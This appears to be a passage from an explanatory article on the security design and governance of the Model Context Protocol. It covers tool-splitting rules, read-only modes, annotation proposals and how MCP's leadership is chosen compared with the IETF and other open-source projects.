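### Removing the unsafe option

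Anthropic also rejects any tool that can both read and change data through a single general-purpose request. A user who lets such a tool run without asking for approval each time may have approved deletions along with searches. The tool's author has to split it into one tool that reads data and another that changes it, even if the description already explains the difference. A client can then run the first tool freely and ask the user before running the second.

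The directory is stricter about money. It doesn't accept servers that transfer funds, so the question of who approves a payment never comes up. This is very safe, but an agent that pays invoices has to get its tools elsewhere.

GitHub offers a milder version, a read-only mode for its MCP server, which about 17% of users have switched on. Many of the others presumably need the server to make changes. A safe design works best when it removes something few people want, and it is a poor substitute for approval when the risky action is the product's purpose.

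### Who proposes what

Bucknall and colleagues derive three possible measures from the history of HTTPS: free, automated scanning and certification of servers, SDKs that warn users about unverified servers, and large buyers or government agencies that insist on verification. They don't ask for a list of new MUSTs, but they add that such measures work only once a specification defines the security feature. The warnings could be the weak point, because people overlooked browser warnings for years and no user is there to see them when an agent works overnight.

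MCP's maintainers prefer to test new features first as opt-in extensions, which may never move into the core protocol. For new annotations, they suggest asking whether each one is a hint or a contract. A hint is still useful if some servers get it wrong. If safety depends on the annotation being true, they want an enforceable control such as authorization or a sandbox. By March 2026, five proposals for annotations or related features were open, including one written jointly by GitHub and OpenAI. An interest group is still discussing how annotations should relate to human approval, according to Model Context Protocol.

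A community group at the OpenID Foundation has chosen three specifications for its December 2026 interoperability event. They cover OAuth 2.1, the new way for clients to identify themselves, and an MCP extension that lets a company's login system control which outside servers its employees' agents can use. The group wants businesses to mix products and "expect the security properties to remain unchanged". A profile has a similar purpose, and the three specifications would be a sensible basis for one. However, the event doesn't require any participant to support all three.

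Bucknall and colleagues also welcome NIST's willingness to work with industry-written protocols, and warn that governments that rely only on the traditional standards process may fall behind.

### Who decides

Anyone may propose a change to MCP, such as a rule that remote servers MUST refuse unknown callers unless the servers' data is public. Six core maintainers make the final technical decisions, and two lead maintainers hold ultimate authority over the protocol. The lead maintainers serve for life, and only they can propose changes to this governance structure. Bucknall and colleagues report that everyone in MCP's leadership works for one of eight companies: AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

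The same eight are the platinum members of the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts both MCP and A2A. The foundation's charter allows no more than eight platinum members. Each appoints one person to the governing board, which controls the budget and considers new projects, and one to the technical committee, which oversees technical direction. The gold members together have one seat on the board, and the lower tiers have none. For the first three years, Anthropic, Block and OpenAI can each veto changes to the charter, because they contributed the founding projects.

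At the IETF, a committee of ten randomly chosen participants selects most of the leaders, usually for two years, and 20 eligible participants can start a procedure to remove one. Companies still have a lot of influence there because they pay many of the people who write the standards, and the most active tenth of contributors wrote between 32% and 42% of drafts in the 2010s. Other Linux Foundation projects also give contributors more say than MCP does. Contributors to Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, elect its steering committee, and PyTorch's core maintainers can remove their lead maintainer by a large majority.

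Bucknall and colleagues worry that MCP's leaders could reject a security measure because it doesn't suit their employers, and that outsiders would have no way to replace them. They don't claim that anyone has abused MCP's arrangements. Someone who disagreed could copy the protocol and develop a rival, but most of the companies that might support the rival already back MCP.

Concentrated authority could also make a mandatory control easier to introduce, as Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge. The IETF couldn't agree to make encryption mandatory in HTTP/2, but browser makers required it anyway. In MCP's case, the contributor who made the proposal on unknown callers would have to convince eight people. Some of them work for Anthropic and OpenAI, which could enforce the rule through their own clients and directories.
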